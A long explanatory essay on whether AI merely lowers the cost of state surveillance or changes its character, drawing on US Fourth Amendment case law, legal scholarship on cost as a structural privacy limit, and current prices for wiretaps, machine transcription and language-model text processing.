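# When cheaper surveillance becomes a different kind of power

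## The claim that AI only makes surveillance cheaper

Surveillance is the systematic collection and use of information about people to know or influence what they do. For most of history it relied on human labour. Officers followed suspects, listeners monitored telephone calls, and clerks kept the files. Computers then took over much of the collecting and filing, and in the last few years artificial intelligence has begun to do the listening and reading as well. AI systems can turn speech into text and match a face to a name. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can summarise a conversation or find one among millions by its subject.

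A common response is that AI changes only the price of surveillance, because police could always follow people, listen to them and keep files on them, and a machine does the same things for less money.

This view rests on consistency, and people can hold it even if they think surveillance is harmful or distrust the police. Suppose an officer may stand on a street corner and write down who goes by. If passers-by have no complaint against the officer, it is hard to see what complaint they gain when a camera replaces the notebook, since the state learns the same facts about the same people. Using a thousand cameras seems permissible too if using each one is, and a city rich enough to post a thousand officers would have been free to do it. If officials use the records for blackmail, that is wrong however the records were made, and the remedy is to punish blackmail. On this view, anyone who objects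 to the camera but not to the officer seems to be defending inefficient policing as the only thing that keeps people safe.

An early version of the claim appears in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chloroform to make illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of it and followed the car carrying the drum. They broke off the chase when the driver began evasive manoeuvres, and they also lost the signal. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked it up at a cabin near Shell Lake, Wisconsin. The officers watched the cabin for three days, got a search warrant and found a drug laboratory. Knotts, who occupied the cabin, argued that tracking the beeper without a warrant had violated his rights. All nine justices ruled against him. Justice William Rehnquist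 reasoned for the majority that anyone could have watched the car on the public road, and that the beeper revealed nothing the police could not have seen by tailing it. He answered the complaint that such devices make the police more effective by writing, "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality".

The officers had in fact failed to tail the car. Rehnquist conceded that they would not have found the cabin with their eyes alone, and thought it made no difference, because a police car could have followed all the way. So he compared the beeper with a tail that never happened. Every version of the claim leans on an imaginary officer of this kind, and he has to be more and more energetic as the machines improve. (Rehnquist left "dragnet-type" tracking for a later case.)

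The argument still has force among Supreme Court justices. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a police demand that Google disclose which phones had been near a robbed credit union. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasonably asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer tailing him for just as long would not. Gorsuch was attacking the legal test his colleagues used, but he agreed with them on other grounds that the police had carried out a search.

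The technology analyst Benedict Evans takes the contrary view in *AI and problems of scale* (2024), arguing that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle". He observes that nobody minds a Wanted poster on the dashboard of a patrol car, but a car whose cameras check every face within a hundred yards against a national list of warrants seems different. Police listening to every call likewise seems different from police listening to one call with a warrant. Evans also grants that some of the alarm about databases in the 1960s and 1970s was just unfamiliarity, and that unease about a new tool can settle.

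### Five stages

Surveillance involves five steps, each with its own cost, though people on both sides tend to argue about it as a single activity with a single price. Following one telephone call through the steps makes it easier to see where the savings fall. Collecting is recording the call. Turning into text or names means typing out the words and identifying the speakers. Linking is joining the transcript to whatever else the files hold on those people, such as other calls, an address or a bank account. Interpreting is working out what the callers meant and whether it matters. Acting is whatever the state then does about it, from a warning visit to an arrest.

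Estimates of surveillance costs don't always cover every step. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of several ways of tracking a suspect but explicitly excludes the cost of reviewing the location data or using it in an investigation. That omission is tolerable for a car's position, but for a year of someone's phone calls, review would be most of the cost.

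Computers made collecting cheap well before 2020. As the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Spying*, describes it, phones track where people are, card companies log what they buy and messaging services log whom they talk to, and cheap storage means that more and more of it stays on file. Linking became cheap too, provided the facts came as tidy entries with a name or number and a time attached. Schneier lists questions that investigators can put to such a database without anyone understanding a word that anybody said. Which red sedans drove down this road in the past month? Which pairs of phones moved towards each other, went dark, and came back on an hour later moving apart? (That last pattern suggests a secret meeting.)

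Before 2020, turning raw material into text or names was only partly automated. A card payment needs no conversion because it arrives as a name and a sum. Software could read number plates and handle clear speech or a good photograph, but people often still had to process bad recordings and crowded images. AI now does much of that work, and it also links untidy material that older databases could not join, such as a nickname in a chat and a face in a video.

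Interpreting the material had hardly become cheaper. Schneier explains why by distinguishing spying from surveillance, which he defines more narrowly than the sense used above. A private detective hired to put someone under surveillance will report where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective hired to spy will bug the house, tap the phone and report the conversations. The difference is between records, often called metadata, and content, meaning what people say or write. The internet made it cheap to collect records in bulk. It did much less for content, because someone still had to listen to the hours of talk from a wiretap. Spyware made phones easier to break into, but the material it collected was no quicker to go through. Chinese censors could block posts that contained certain words, but Schneier considers that method coarse and easy to bypass. In his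 account, the need for human labour had always prevented mass spying.

AI can do the work of human listeners. It can sort millions of conversations by topic, or find everyone who is planning to attend a protest. It can also work out who runs an organisation by looking for a person who gives similar instructions to several others, then tracing who those people pass the instructions on to. Schneier gives no prices, and he admits that the tools miss things and make mistakes, as human listeners do. His more important point is that anyone with the necessary computers can copy a tool a million times, which nobody can do with a trained listener.

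Schneier's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) made the argument as a forecast. By March 2026, *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) could cite an ongoing dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which was partly about domestic surveillance. Yank-Jacobs takes the distinction between surveillance and spying from Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, who draws it slightly differently from Schneier. For Hitzig, surveillance tracks what people do, while spying infers their intent from what they say, think and feel. Yank-Jacobs mentions studies that claim to diagnose illness from tone of voice alone, and models that can work out where a photograph was taken, so a recording or a photograph can reveal things a person never put into words. In both versions, interpretation was the last stage of learning about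 people that needed human labour, but Hitzig's version includes much more material to interpret.

Acting on what surveillance finds is the part AI has changed least. An arrest still takes officers, a vehicle and a cell. The cost of a sanction falls along with the other costs of surveillance only when the sanction is itself an entry in a computer, such as a frozen account.

Someone who defends the claim can accept all of this and reply that a machine now interprets the call as a human listener used to, so the caller is no worse off. That reply is hard to fault for a single call. It is less obviously right for all calls together, because not every call had a human listener for the machine to replace.

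### The legal terms

Much of the argument has taken place in American courts, under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Bomboy (2026) quotes the amendment in full in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*. The amendment gives people a right to be secure in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" (effects are personal property) against unreasonable searches and seizures. It also bars judges from issuing a warrant without probable cause, backed by an oath, and a specific description of the place to search and the things to seize.

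Under the Fourth Amendment, a search is a government act that intrudes on an interest the Amendment protects. The police normally need a warrant to conduct one. If an act isn't a search, the Amendment does not apply, so the police need neither a judge's approval nor any suspicion, and may repeat the act as often as they can afford to. Under *Knotts*, tailing a car on a public road is not a search, so money, rather than the Amendment, limits how many tails the police can run.

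Judges once looked for a physical intrusion when deciding whether surveillance was a search. In 1928 the Supreme Court allowed a wiretap because the agents had not trespassed on the defendant's property. It abandoned that approach in *Katz v. United States*, where FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth and overheard a man passing on betting information. The Supreme Court (1967) held that this was a search, although nobody had entered the booth, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". In a separate opinion, Justice John Harlan supplied the test that courts still use, which requires that a person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to accept the expectation as reasonable. What people knowingly expose to the public gets no protection.

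The Supreme Court has never said whether "reasonable" in the Katz test refers to the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect, as Gorsuch complained in *Chatrie*. People expect not to be followed everywhere partly because following someone is so expensive. If the test depends on what people do expect, then as tracking gets cheaper and better known, people will expect less privacy and the law will protect less. If it depends on what they should expect, a lower price doesn't by itself change what the law protects.

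Under the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company or another person. The Supreme Court applied it to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to telephone records in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Smith*, a woman in Baltimore had been getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. The police came to suspect Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, had the telephone company install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a line dials but not the conversation. It recorded a call to the victim. The majority held that Smith had given the number to the company and so took the risk that the company would tell the police. He had conceded that he could expect no privacy in a number he gave to a human operator, and the majority saw no reason for a different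 result "because the telephone company has decided to automate". The claim that AI only makes surveillance cheaper draws on this reasoning as much as on the sentence in *Knotts*.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, writing that assuming a risk implies a choice, and that someone who cannot manage without a telephone has none. He also pointed out that the government could shrink the protection just by announcing that it would monitor random samples of mail or calls.

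Together, *Katz* and *Smith* left the content of a call well protected and the record of it hardly protected at all. Most of the justices accepted that gap when the record was a list of dialled numbers. Phones now produce far richer records, and in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court held by six to three that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, even two hours of it. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent made an argument similar in spirit to the claim that AI only makes surveillance cheaper. He argued that if a traveller had let a travel agency keep a detailed chronicle of his trips in return for its advice, a nineteenth-century grand jury could have demanded that chronicle and nobody would have called it a search. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) interprets the decision as leaving *Smith* and *Miller* in force for a shrinking range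 of records. The new limits of that range are unclear. In 2025, as the lawyer William Fallon notes, Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

When police need a warrant and no emergency excuses them from getting one, they must persuade a neutral magistrate that they have met two requirements, probable cause and particularity, which the Supreme Court restated in *Chatrie*. Probable cause means a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in the place they want to search. Particularity means that the warrant defines the scope of the search closely enough to prevent a general rummage. Both requirements assume that officers already have some reason to look in one place rather than another, which fits badly with a machine that reads everything to find out whom to suspect.

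### What would count for and against it

The claim is partly a prediction about how states behave, so evidence can support or weaken it. It would be supported if agencies that bought AI tools kept watching the same sort of suspects on the same sort of grounds and just spent less. It would also be supported if a shortage of people to act on the results kept the number of targets roughly the same, or if the harms turned out to be old abuses that were wrong regardless of what the surveillance cost. Falling prices are not evidence against the claim, since they are what it predicts. Its opponents need a test for when a difference of degree has become a difference in kind.

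Critics of the claim would have a stronger case if agencies were doing things that no earlier budget could have bought. Schneier's best candidate is surveillance "backwards in time", which means finding out where someone was last year, when nobody had any reason to watch them. However much an agency spends, it can't go back and have that person followed. Evidence that people suspected of nothing have begun to avoid certain meetings or subjects would also weaken the claim, because surveillance that affects the whole population is hard to describe as the old practice done for less money. The claim's defenders can answer that detectives have always questioned witnesses and dug out old files, and that a searchable archive only helps them do this better. But that answer is limited by what witnesses remembered and files contained, and the police had no file on most people who had never come to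 their attention.

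## Cost as an unwritten limit on the state

The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that the expense of surveillance had long protected people, often where no law did. People who say that AI only lowers the price of surveillance usually assume that the price mattered only to the state.

Surden starts by observing that law is one of several things that stop people from acting, all of which work by making the act harder or riskier. A trespass law threatens intruders with a penalty, and a fence makes them climb. He then borrows a definition from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a person has a negative right when other people have a duty to refrain from doing something to them. If a barrier other than law reliably makes them refrain, the protected person is in much the same position as someone with a legal right.

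Practical barriers such as labour and expense can protect people even when nobody intended them to and no law requires it. Surden calls these barriers latent structural constraints, or, more briefly, they are structural limits. His best example is the paper court file. Court records have long contained social security numbers and financial details, and the public could read them. But a reader had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and go through thousands of pages by hand, so hardly anyone searched strangers' records in bulk. Searchable court records on public websites removed most of that labour.

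The next premise is that society relies on such barriers. Legislators seldom ban what nobody can afford to do, so the lack of a law doesn't show that anyone thought the conduct harmless. This is the weakest step in the argument. Surden concedes that it is often unclear whether officials chose to rely on expense to protect an interest or never thought about it, and people can benefit from an accident without being entitled to keep the benefit. For example, a man who has a sea view only because his neighbour is too poor to build has no right to the view. Surden asks only that policymakers consider whether they would have passed a law had the barrier not been there, and he leaves the decision to them.

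When technology lowers the cost of surveillance, the protection that the high cost provided disappears, sometimes quite suddenly. Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a law. Everyone would notice the loss if a legislature repealed a ban on searching strangers' files, but a cheaper machine causes the same loss without a vote and possibly without debate.

The last step is to replace the lost cost with a legal limit. Surden says only that policymakers "can elect" to do this, and he wants them to do it sparingly, because expense is indiscriminate. The labour of searching paper files held back historians as well as identity thieves. He would have lawmakers ask which cost a technology reduces and what unwanted conduct that cost was preventing, then restrict only that conduct. The legal limit will usually be weaker than the cost it replaces, because an agency can break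 a law but can't do what it can't afford. The law deters an agency only as far as it expects to be caught and punished, and with secret surveillance the chance of being caught may be small.

### Judges and the old balance

Surden was writing for policymakers, but Orin Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, finds a similar pattern in what judges already do. Under equilibrium adjustment, courts tighten legal protection when a new technology gives the police much more power, and loosen it when technology helps criminals. Kerr compares judges to drivers trying to hold a steady speed through mountains, who press the accelerator on the way up and ease off on the way down. To show this pattern, he imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools, then adds the tools one at a time.

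The adjustment sometimes favours the police over privacy. Before cars, smugglers had to carry contraband in a sack or a wagon, slowly and more or less in the open. A car let them lock it in the boot and drive for hours. Kerr thinks this explains why American police may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause. He finds the official reasons for the rule feeble.

Kerr also reads the beeper cases as adjustment. In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court let the police follow a beeper along public roads without a warrant. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it required a warrant once agents used a beeper to learn what was inside a private home. Together, the decisions left the police with roughly the powers they had when they relied on their eyes. Kerr noted that beepers and GPS trackers also made following people "easier and cheaper", but the Court gave that no weight in *Knotts*.

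Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that equilibrium-adjustment doesn't easily explain many of the Supreme Court's cases and doesn't help with the hardest ones. Kerr conceded part of this in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, writing that judges can pick different starting points and reach different results, and that the theory frames the debate without settling it. This is a serious problem for arguments from cost, because a judge told to restore a balance still needs some way to measure it.

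The lawyer Scott Greenfield raised another objection, which Blackman (2011) quotes in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article*. He thought the balance that matters is between the police and citizens, since the Fourth Amendment protects everyone, not just the people who get arrested. Lower prices strengthen this objection. A cheap tracker changes little for a major drug dealer whom the police would have tailed anyway, but a good deal for the many people who were never worth the cost of tailing.

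Kerr also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled before ruling on it, because early rulings are likely to be wrong. But if the price keeps falling, that may never happen, and the police can use the technology in the meantime.

The Supreme Court took up GPS soon after Kerr's article appeared. In the Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), agents without a valid warrant had put a GPS device on the Jeep of Antoine Jones, a suspected cocaine distributor, and followed it for four weeks. All nine justices called this a search. Five joined an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that rested on the agents' physical intrusion on Jones's property. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three others, thought the attachment beside the point and objected to the length of the tracking. (*Jones* is also an early case on aggregation, the joining of many separate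 facts into one revealing picture.)

Alito's reasoning is close to Surden's. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. GPS made such tracking easy and cheap. On this account, expense limited the number of tails and also made the police save them for serious cases, which is part of what a warrant is supposed to do.

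Scalia wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. In the same opinion, Alito responded by asking whether anyone could imagine an eighteenth-century constable hiding in a coach for weeks to track its owner, and joked that the job would need a very tiny constable with incredible fortitude and patience. He was criticizing Scalia's use of history, but the objection also applies to *Knotts*, where Justice Rehnquist had asked what a police car could have seen if it had followed all the way. Alito instead considered what police forces would really have done, given the cost.

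Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking. She wrote that because a tracker is cheap and secret, it avoids two ordinary checks on the police, limited resources and community hostility. She did not think it decisive that officers could lawfully have collected the same facts by conventional means.

Alito gave no figures, however, and said only that four weeks was surely past the line. He also left room for longer tracking in "extraordinary" cases. Scalia reasonably asked why a drug conspiracy involving large sums of cash wasn't extraordinary, and what Alito would do about two days of tracking for someone suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months for a suspected terrorist. Kerr has nonetheless come to see the general approach as established. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him calling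 it the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology" after two later cases about phones.

### The price of a tail

At a congressional hearing shortly after *Jones*, Representative Trey Gowdy asked how GPS tracking was any different from following someone on the street. Soltani recalls in *The Cost of Surveillance* that this exchange inspired him and Kevin Bankston to work out the costs.

Bankston and Soltani begin with the pay of an FBI agent of average experience, which came to $130,962 a year with benefits and extra pay for long hours. Agents averaged a fifty-hour week, or 2,600 hours a year, so an hour of an agent's time cost about $50. Following someone secretly on foot takes about five agents, placed so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the target turns, and costs $250 an hour. Following someone by car takes five agents in separate cars. Each car adds $5 an hour, assuming the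 target drives a quarter of the time, for a total of $275 an hour.

A beeper cuts the team to one car with two agents, one to drive and one to work the receiver, at $105 an hour. Fitting and removing the beeper takes another four hours of agents' time, which costs $200. A GPS tracker also costs $200 to fit and remove, plus a service fee of about $40 a month, but nobody has to follow the car. Tracking a phone is cheaper still, because the suspect already carries the device. In 2009 the carrier Sprint charged police $30 a month to locate a customer.

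| Method | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car, two agents | $2,520 | $70,560 | $105.00 |
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

Over 28 days, the five-car pursuit costs 2.6 times as much as the beeper, 770 times as much as GPS, and 6,160 times as much as Sprint's fee. The beeper costs 295 times as much as GPS. The beeper had made the team smaller, but two agents still had to sit in a car. The big saving came when agents no longer had to be on duty while the suspect moved.

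Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and counts as a search. The beeper saves much less than that, so the rule is consistent with *Knotts*. GPS tracking easily meets the threshold, so the rule treats it as a search in *Jones*, and it treats tracking a phone through its carrier the same way. They offer the rule as a supplement to the *Katz* test. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose work they build on, had suggested measuring the balance by results, so that solving a crime should take about as long on average as it used to. Cost is easier to establish than that average for a single technique in a single case.

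The essay also reports that the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use when *Jones* was decided. Following those 3,000 people covertly, with five agents per target, would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the Bureau had. That figure assumes that each agent works around the clock. If agents work fifty hours a week, continuous surveillance of one target takes nearly seventeen of them, so the entire FBI could have followed about 820 people and done nothing else. Four weeks of GPS tracking for all 3,000 people would have cost $720,000, compared with $554 million for five-car pursuit.

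### Testing the tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but defend it as a clear benchmark that courts can apply. Any multiple between 3 and 294 would separate the beeper from 28 days of GPS tracking, so the two precedents fit a fivefold or hundredfold rule just as well. The law already uses arbitrary numbers, such as speed limits and voting ages, so this would be a minor objection if the rest of the calculation were reliable.

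The tenfold rule is less firm than it looks, because the cost ratio depends on how long the tracking lasts. The GPS device costs $240 whether the police use it for an afternoon or a month, while every other method in the table except the phone costs more with each hour. By the essay's figures, the beeper becomes ten times as expensive as GPS only after about 21 hours, so under the rule a shorter period of GPS tracking would not be a search. That matches Alito's view that short-term tracking is acceptable, though it seems odd for the limit to depend on a service fee and the time it takes to install a device in a car.

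The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with five cars instead of the beeper, the GPS device crosses the line after less than nine hours. The beeper's position is even less certain. It is moderately cheaper than the five-car team, but it costs $200 more than one car with two agents because somebody has to install it. A court could choose either comparison, depending on whether it imagined the police trying to avoid notice.

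Bankston and Soltani say that the right comparison is with the previous generation of technology, and they cite Kerr's view that judges may use any reference point before the change in question. Gradual improvement can therefore defeat the rule. Suppose the cost of following someone falls from $275 an hour to $55, then to $11, then to $2.20. Each fall is only fivefold, so no new device triggers the rule, yet the total fall is 125-fold. Bankston and Soltani partly see the problem. Tracking a phone at Sprint's fee is only eight times cheaper than using GPS, and they avoid the awkward result by putting phones and GPS in the same generation, so that both are compared with the beeper. But someone has to decide what counts as a generation, and the rule was meant to spare judges that sort of decision. A better version would compare each new technique with the last one on which the courts had ruled,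 so that successive falls in cost accumulate.

The rule also depends on prices that have little to do with privacy. T-Mobile charged $100 a day for phone locations, or $2,800 over 28 days, which is 93 times Sprint's fee for much the same service. If a carrier charged $300 a day, the beeper would cost less than ten times as much, and tracking that carrier's customers would no longer count as a search under the rule. Bankston and Soltani note that the law lets carriers recover only reasonable costs, which makes the example unlikely. It would still be strange for people's constitutional protection to depend on what their phone company charges the police.

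The rule also doesn't account for what else a device collects. A Stingray, which imitates a mobile phone mast, gathers information about the phones near it, including those of people nobody suspects. Because agents have to drive it around, it costs $105 an hour and passes the test as easily as the beeper does. Bankston and Soltani answer that courts can still require a warrant when agents use a Stingray to track a phone inside a private space, as in *Karo*. That would help a suspect at home, but it would not protect bystanders in the street.

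The most familiar objection comes from *Knotts*: that the rule equates police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome greater efficiency and object only to radical increases in police power without new legal checks. They also apply the rule to mass tracking, which Judge Richard Posner had described as possibly just "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers". Bankston and Soltani think this efficiency matters because no government could have hired that many officers.

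Their reply is stronger than it first appears, because calling something a search doesn't forbid it. Police with probable cause can get a warrant and keep nearly all of the saving. Officers with only a hunch would have to put five cars on the road or give up. That is a real burden in the early stages of an investigation, when a hunch may be all anyone has, but officers bore the same burden before GPS existed.

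### Cheapness as a benefit

The law professor Ric Simmons, in *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, rejects the idea of keeping police and criminals in balance. He thinks of criminal justice as an industry that should produce as much crime control as it can for what it costs, and counts lost privacy among the costs. His formula is

(C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>P</sub>) × X = E(S<sub>1</sub>) + P(S<sub>2</sub>)

On the left, C<sub>A</sub> is what the police spend and C<sub>P</sub> is the cost in privacy. On the right, E is the chance that the surveillance helps to convict the offender and P is the chance that it prevents a crime, each multiplied by the seriousness of the crime concerned. X is productivity, the benefit per unit of cost. Simmons would make it easy for the police to use methods with a high X and require more suspicion for methods with a low X.

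GPS reduces what the police spend and makes them less likely to lose the suspect. Simmons's formula counts both in its favour, so GPS is the better method unless the extra loss of privacy outweighs them together. He therefore thinks Alito and like-minded judges have the analysis "backward", because they treat saving public money as evidence of intrusion. He doesn't say that *Jones* was wrongly decided. The loss of privacy from four weeks of tracking may well outweigh the savings, but he wants courts to examine the intrusion itself instead of inferring it from the price.

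Simmons sets out the opposing view, which he calls the "channeling" argument for expense. In 1971 Justice John Harlan worried in a dissent that if the police could freely send informants wearing hidden transmitters, they would eavesdrop more widely and with less reason. The argument is that expense limits surveillance because the police save expensive methods for people they already have grounds to suspect. Simmons grants that this is intuitively appealing, but he finds the link between expense and intrusion too crude for courts to rely on. A cheaper method isn't always used more widely, and wider use needn't be intrusive enough to require a warrant.

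Simmons is right that price is a poor measure of intrusion, as the Stingray shows. But his own economics gives a reason to expect cheap surveillance to spread. He points out that the police pay the administrative cost of surveillance, while the people they watch bear the privacy cost. When the administrative cost falls and the privacy cost doesn't, the police have reason to do more surveillance than is good for society. Simmons runs into this problem with cameras in a park. He considers one camera no worse than a patrolling officer, but finds this harder to maintain as cameras fill every public place in the city.

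His formula also needs an exchange rate between dollars and privacy, and he accepts that reasonable people will disagree about it. The main advantage of Bankston and Soltani's rule is that it needs no such rate, only a payroll and a price list. The rule shows when an old restraint has gone, but whether the loss matters enough to call for a new one is closer to the questions Simmons and Surden ask.

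### Equipment and review

One cost that Bankston and Soltani leave out is equipment, because an agency spreads it over many cases. They count only what each investigation adds. This is close to marginal cost, which is the cost of watching one more person, or watching for one more hour, once the system exists. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in the *Jones* litigation, observed that an extra day, week or month of GPS tracking has a marginal cost of effectively zero. Marginal cost is the right figure for asking what restrains an agency that already owns the equipment, but it doesn't show whether a small police force could afford to buy a citywide camera network.

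The $240 estimate for 28 days of GPS tracking also leaves out the cost of reviewing the data. Agents who tail a car review what they see as they go, such as the suspect parking, meeting someone and handing over a bag. A GPS log is a list of times and positions that somebody still has to read. If an agent spent an hour a day on it, the 28-day cost would rise to $1,640, and the beeper would be 43 times as expensive instead of 295. At about five hours a day, GPS would no longer be ten times cheaper than the beeper, but reading a car's movements off a map rarely takes that long.

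Other material takes much longer to go through. Ginsburg noted that using cameras to match a week of continuous surveillance by officers would take both a dense network of cameras and the manpower to piece the photographs together. Surden had also named the cost of searching and analysing large amounts of information as a barrier that protects anonymity. If the agents had also hidden a microphone in the car, one of them would have needed 672 hours to listen to everything it recorded over the 28 days. At $50 an hour, that would have cost $33,600, the same as having an agent follow the suspect on foot for the whole four weeks. Nearly all of that is the cost of the agent's time, which AI lowers, so a cheaper microphone would barely change the total.

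## What it costs to listen and read

Someone who needs a recording transcribed can now choose a person or a machine, sometimes on the same web page. Rev's *Human Transcription Services* lists human transcription from $1.99 a minute ($119.40 an hour), with a guarantee of at least 99% accuracy. Machine transcription costs $0.25 a minute ($15 an hour), and the company promises at least 95% accuracy. The machine version costs about an eighth as much, and Rev's machine price is high for the market.

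Human transcription costs more than twice the $50 that Bankston and Soltani estimated for an hour of an FBI agent's time. An agent who only listens and takes notes costs less because typing up a conversation takes longer than hearing it. Neither figure includes the cost of obtaining the recording.

### What the police pay

Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in the United States in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The average wiretap cost $92,963 and ran for 47 days, or nearly $2,000 a day. The cost figure covers installing the tap and monitoring the conversations, and is based on the 804 wiretaps for which prosecutors supplied costs. The count of 1,735 excludes foreign intelligence interceptions (U.S. Courts, *2025 Wiretap Report*, 2026).

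Very little of this money goes to the telephone company. Gizmodo reported some years ago that Verizon charged $775 for the first month of a wiretap and $500 for each month after that, while the smaller carrier Cricket charged about $250 per wiretap. At Verizon's rates, a 47-day tap would cost $1,275.

Most of the rest is wages. An older federal table, U.S. Courts' *Report by Judges of Court-Authorized Intercepts of Wire, Oral, or Electronic Communications*, separates manpower from other costs for each wiretap reported in 2006. The first twenty with costs listed, from Alabama, Alaska, Arizona and eastern Arkansas, came to $1.69 million, of which 84% was manpower. Agents on those cases intercepted 36,550 communications, at about $46 each, and counted 6,331 as incriminating. They intercepted nearly five others for every incriminating one, even though they had to justify their choice of targets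 to a judge. Federal law adds to the labour by requiring agents to minimise the interception of irrelevant talk, which in practice usually means that somebody listens live and stops when the conversation moves to an unrelated subject, such as the speakers' children.

Human listening has hardly become cheaper. The average wiretap cost $57,669 in 1998, according to U.S. Courts' *Average Cost per Order*, and the 2025 figure is 61% higher. Consumer prices roughly doubled in between, so the real cost fell by perhaps a fifth over 27 years. According to Schneier, the labour of listening kept spying on conversations from becoming a mass activity.

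### What machines charge to transcribe

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI products, publishes prices and word error rates for dozens of speech recognition systems. Its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines word error rate, its measure of accuracy, as the number of words the system substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The table converts some prices from the company's *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* to dollars per hour of audio.

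| System | Price per hour | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun StepAudio 2.5 ASR | $0.02 | 4.7% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, hosted by Groq | $0.04 | 4.6% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.10 | 2.0% |
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | $0.17 | 1.7% |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | $0.27 | 3.3% |
| Amazon Transcribe | $0.36 | 4.1% |
| Google Chirp 3 | $0.96 | 4.3% |

Paying more doesn't reliably buy accuracy. Google's system costs nearly ten times as much as Microsoft's and makes twice as many errors. Microsoft's price is a launch offer that ends at the close of 2026, according to *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), but the cheaper systems in the table suggest that it isn't far below what the market can sustain.

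Whisper matters because OpenAI released it openly, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Brown University does this in a transcription service for its staff and students, which includes Whisper and another open system, Qwen3-ASR, according to Brown University CCV's *Comparing Speech-to-text Models*. A police force could do the same, and no supplier could refuse. Quality depends on who runs the model. Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 4.1% for Whisper Large v3 at one hosting company and 10.1% at another.

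At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 15-minute conversation contains 2,250 words. Microsoft's system would get about 45 of them wrong and Groq's about 104. A reader could still follow either transcript, though one error can matter a great deal if the wrong word is a name or "not".

These rates probably make the machines look more accurate than they would be on everyday conversation. The recordings include parliamentary speeches and companies' earnings calls, where people mostly speak clearly and in turn. Earnings calls do include telephone sound and a range of accents, but they are very different from a private call in which people talk over each other on a bad line. For other languages, Microsoft reports an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages on a public test called FLEURS, compared with 2.0% on Artificial Analysis's recordings. FLEURS consists of sentences read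 aloud, and the error rates for some languages may be much higher than the average. Rev, which sells both human and machine transcription, still recommends human transcribers for recordings with accents or background noise.

Transcription systems also have to identify who said what. Artificial Analysis separately measures the share of words that a system assigns to the wrong speaker. A telephone company can often avoid the problem by recording each end of the call on its own channel, but this isn't possible with a hidden microphone in a room.

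Live transcription costs more. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* lists a price of $0.0045 a minute for finished recordings, while OpenAI's *GPT Live Transcribe* lists $0.017, or $1.02 an hour. An agency would have to pay the higher price to interrupt a crime in progress, but it could wait for the recording to find out who has been discussing a strike. Even live transcription is cheap compared with a wiretap. In an example in AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Pricing*, a business pays $20,000 a month to transcribe 200,000 live ten-minute calls at a cent a minute. An average wiretap costs the police that much in ten days.

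### What machines charge to read

Each hour of talk yields 9,000 words of transcript, a lot of text to process. Companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In early 2026 GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, cost $0.40 per million output tokens, according to the website Live in the Future, and the much more capable GPT-5.2 cost $14. Input tokens cost less than output tokens, so applying the output price to everything overstates the bill.

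Even so, the cost is tiny. A 15-minute conversation comes to about 3,000 tokens, and instructions and a short summary might add 300. At $0.40 per million tokens, the small model would summarise the conversation for about an eighth of a cent. GPT-5.2 would do it for less than five cents. Sorting a text message into a category, such as "mentions a protest", might take 250 tokens, including the instructions, so the small model could sort 10,000 messages for a dollar.

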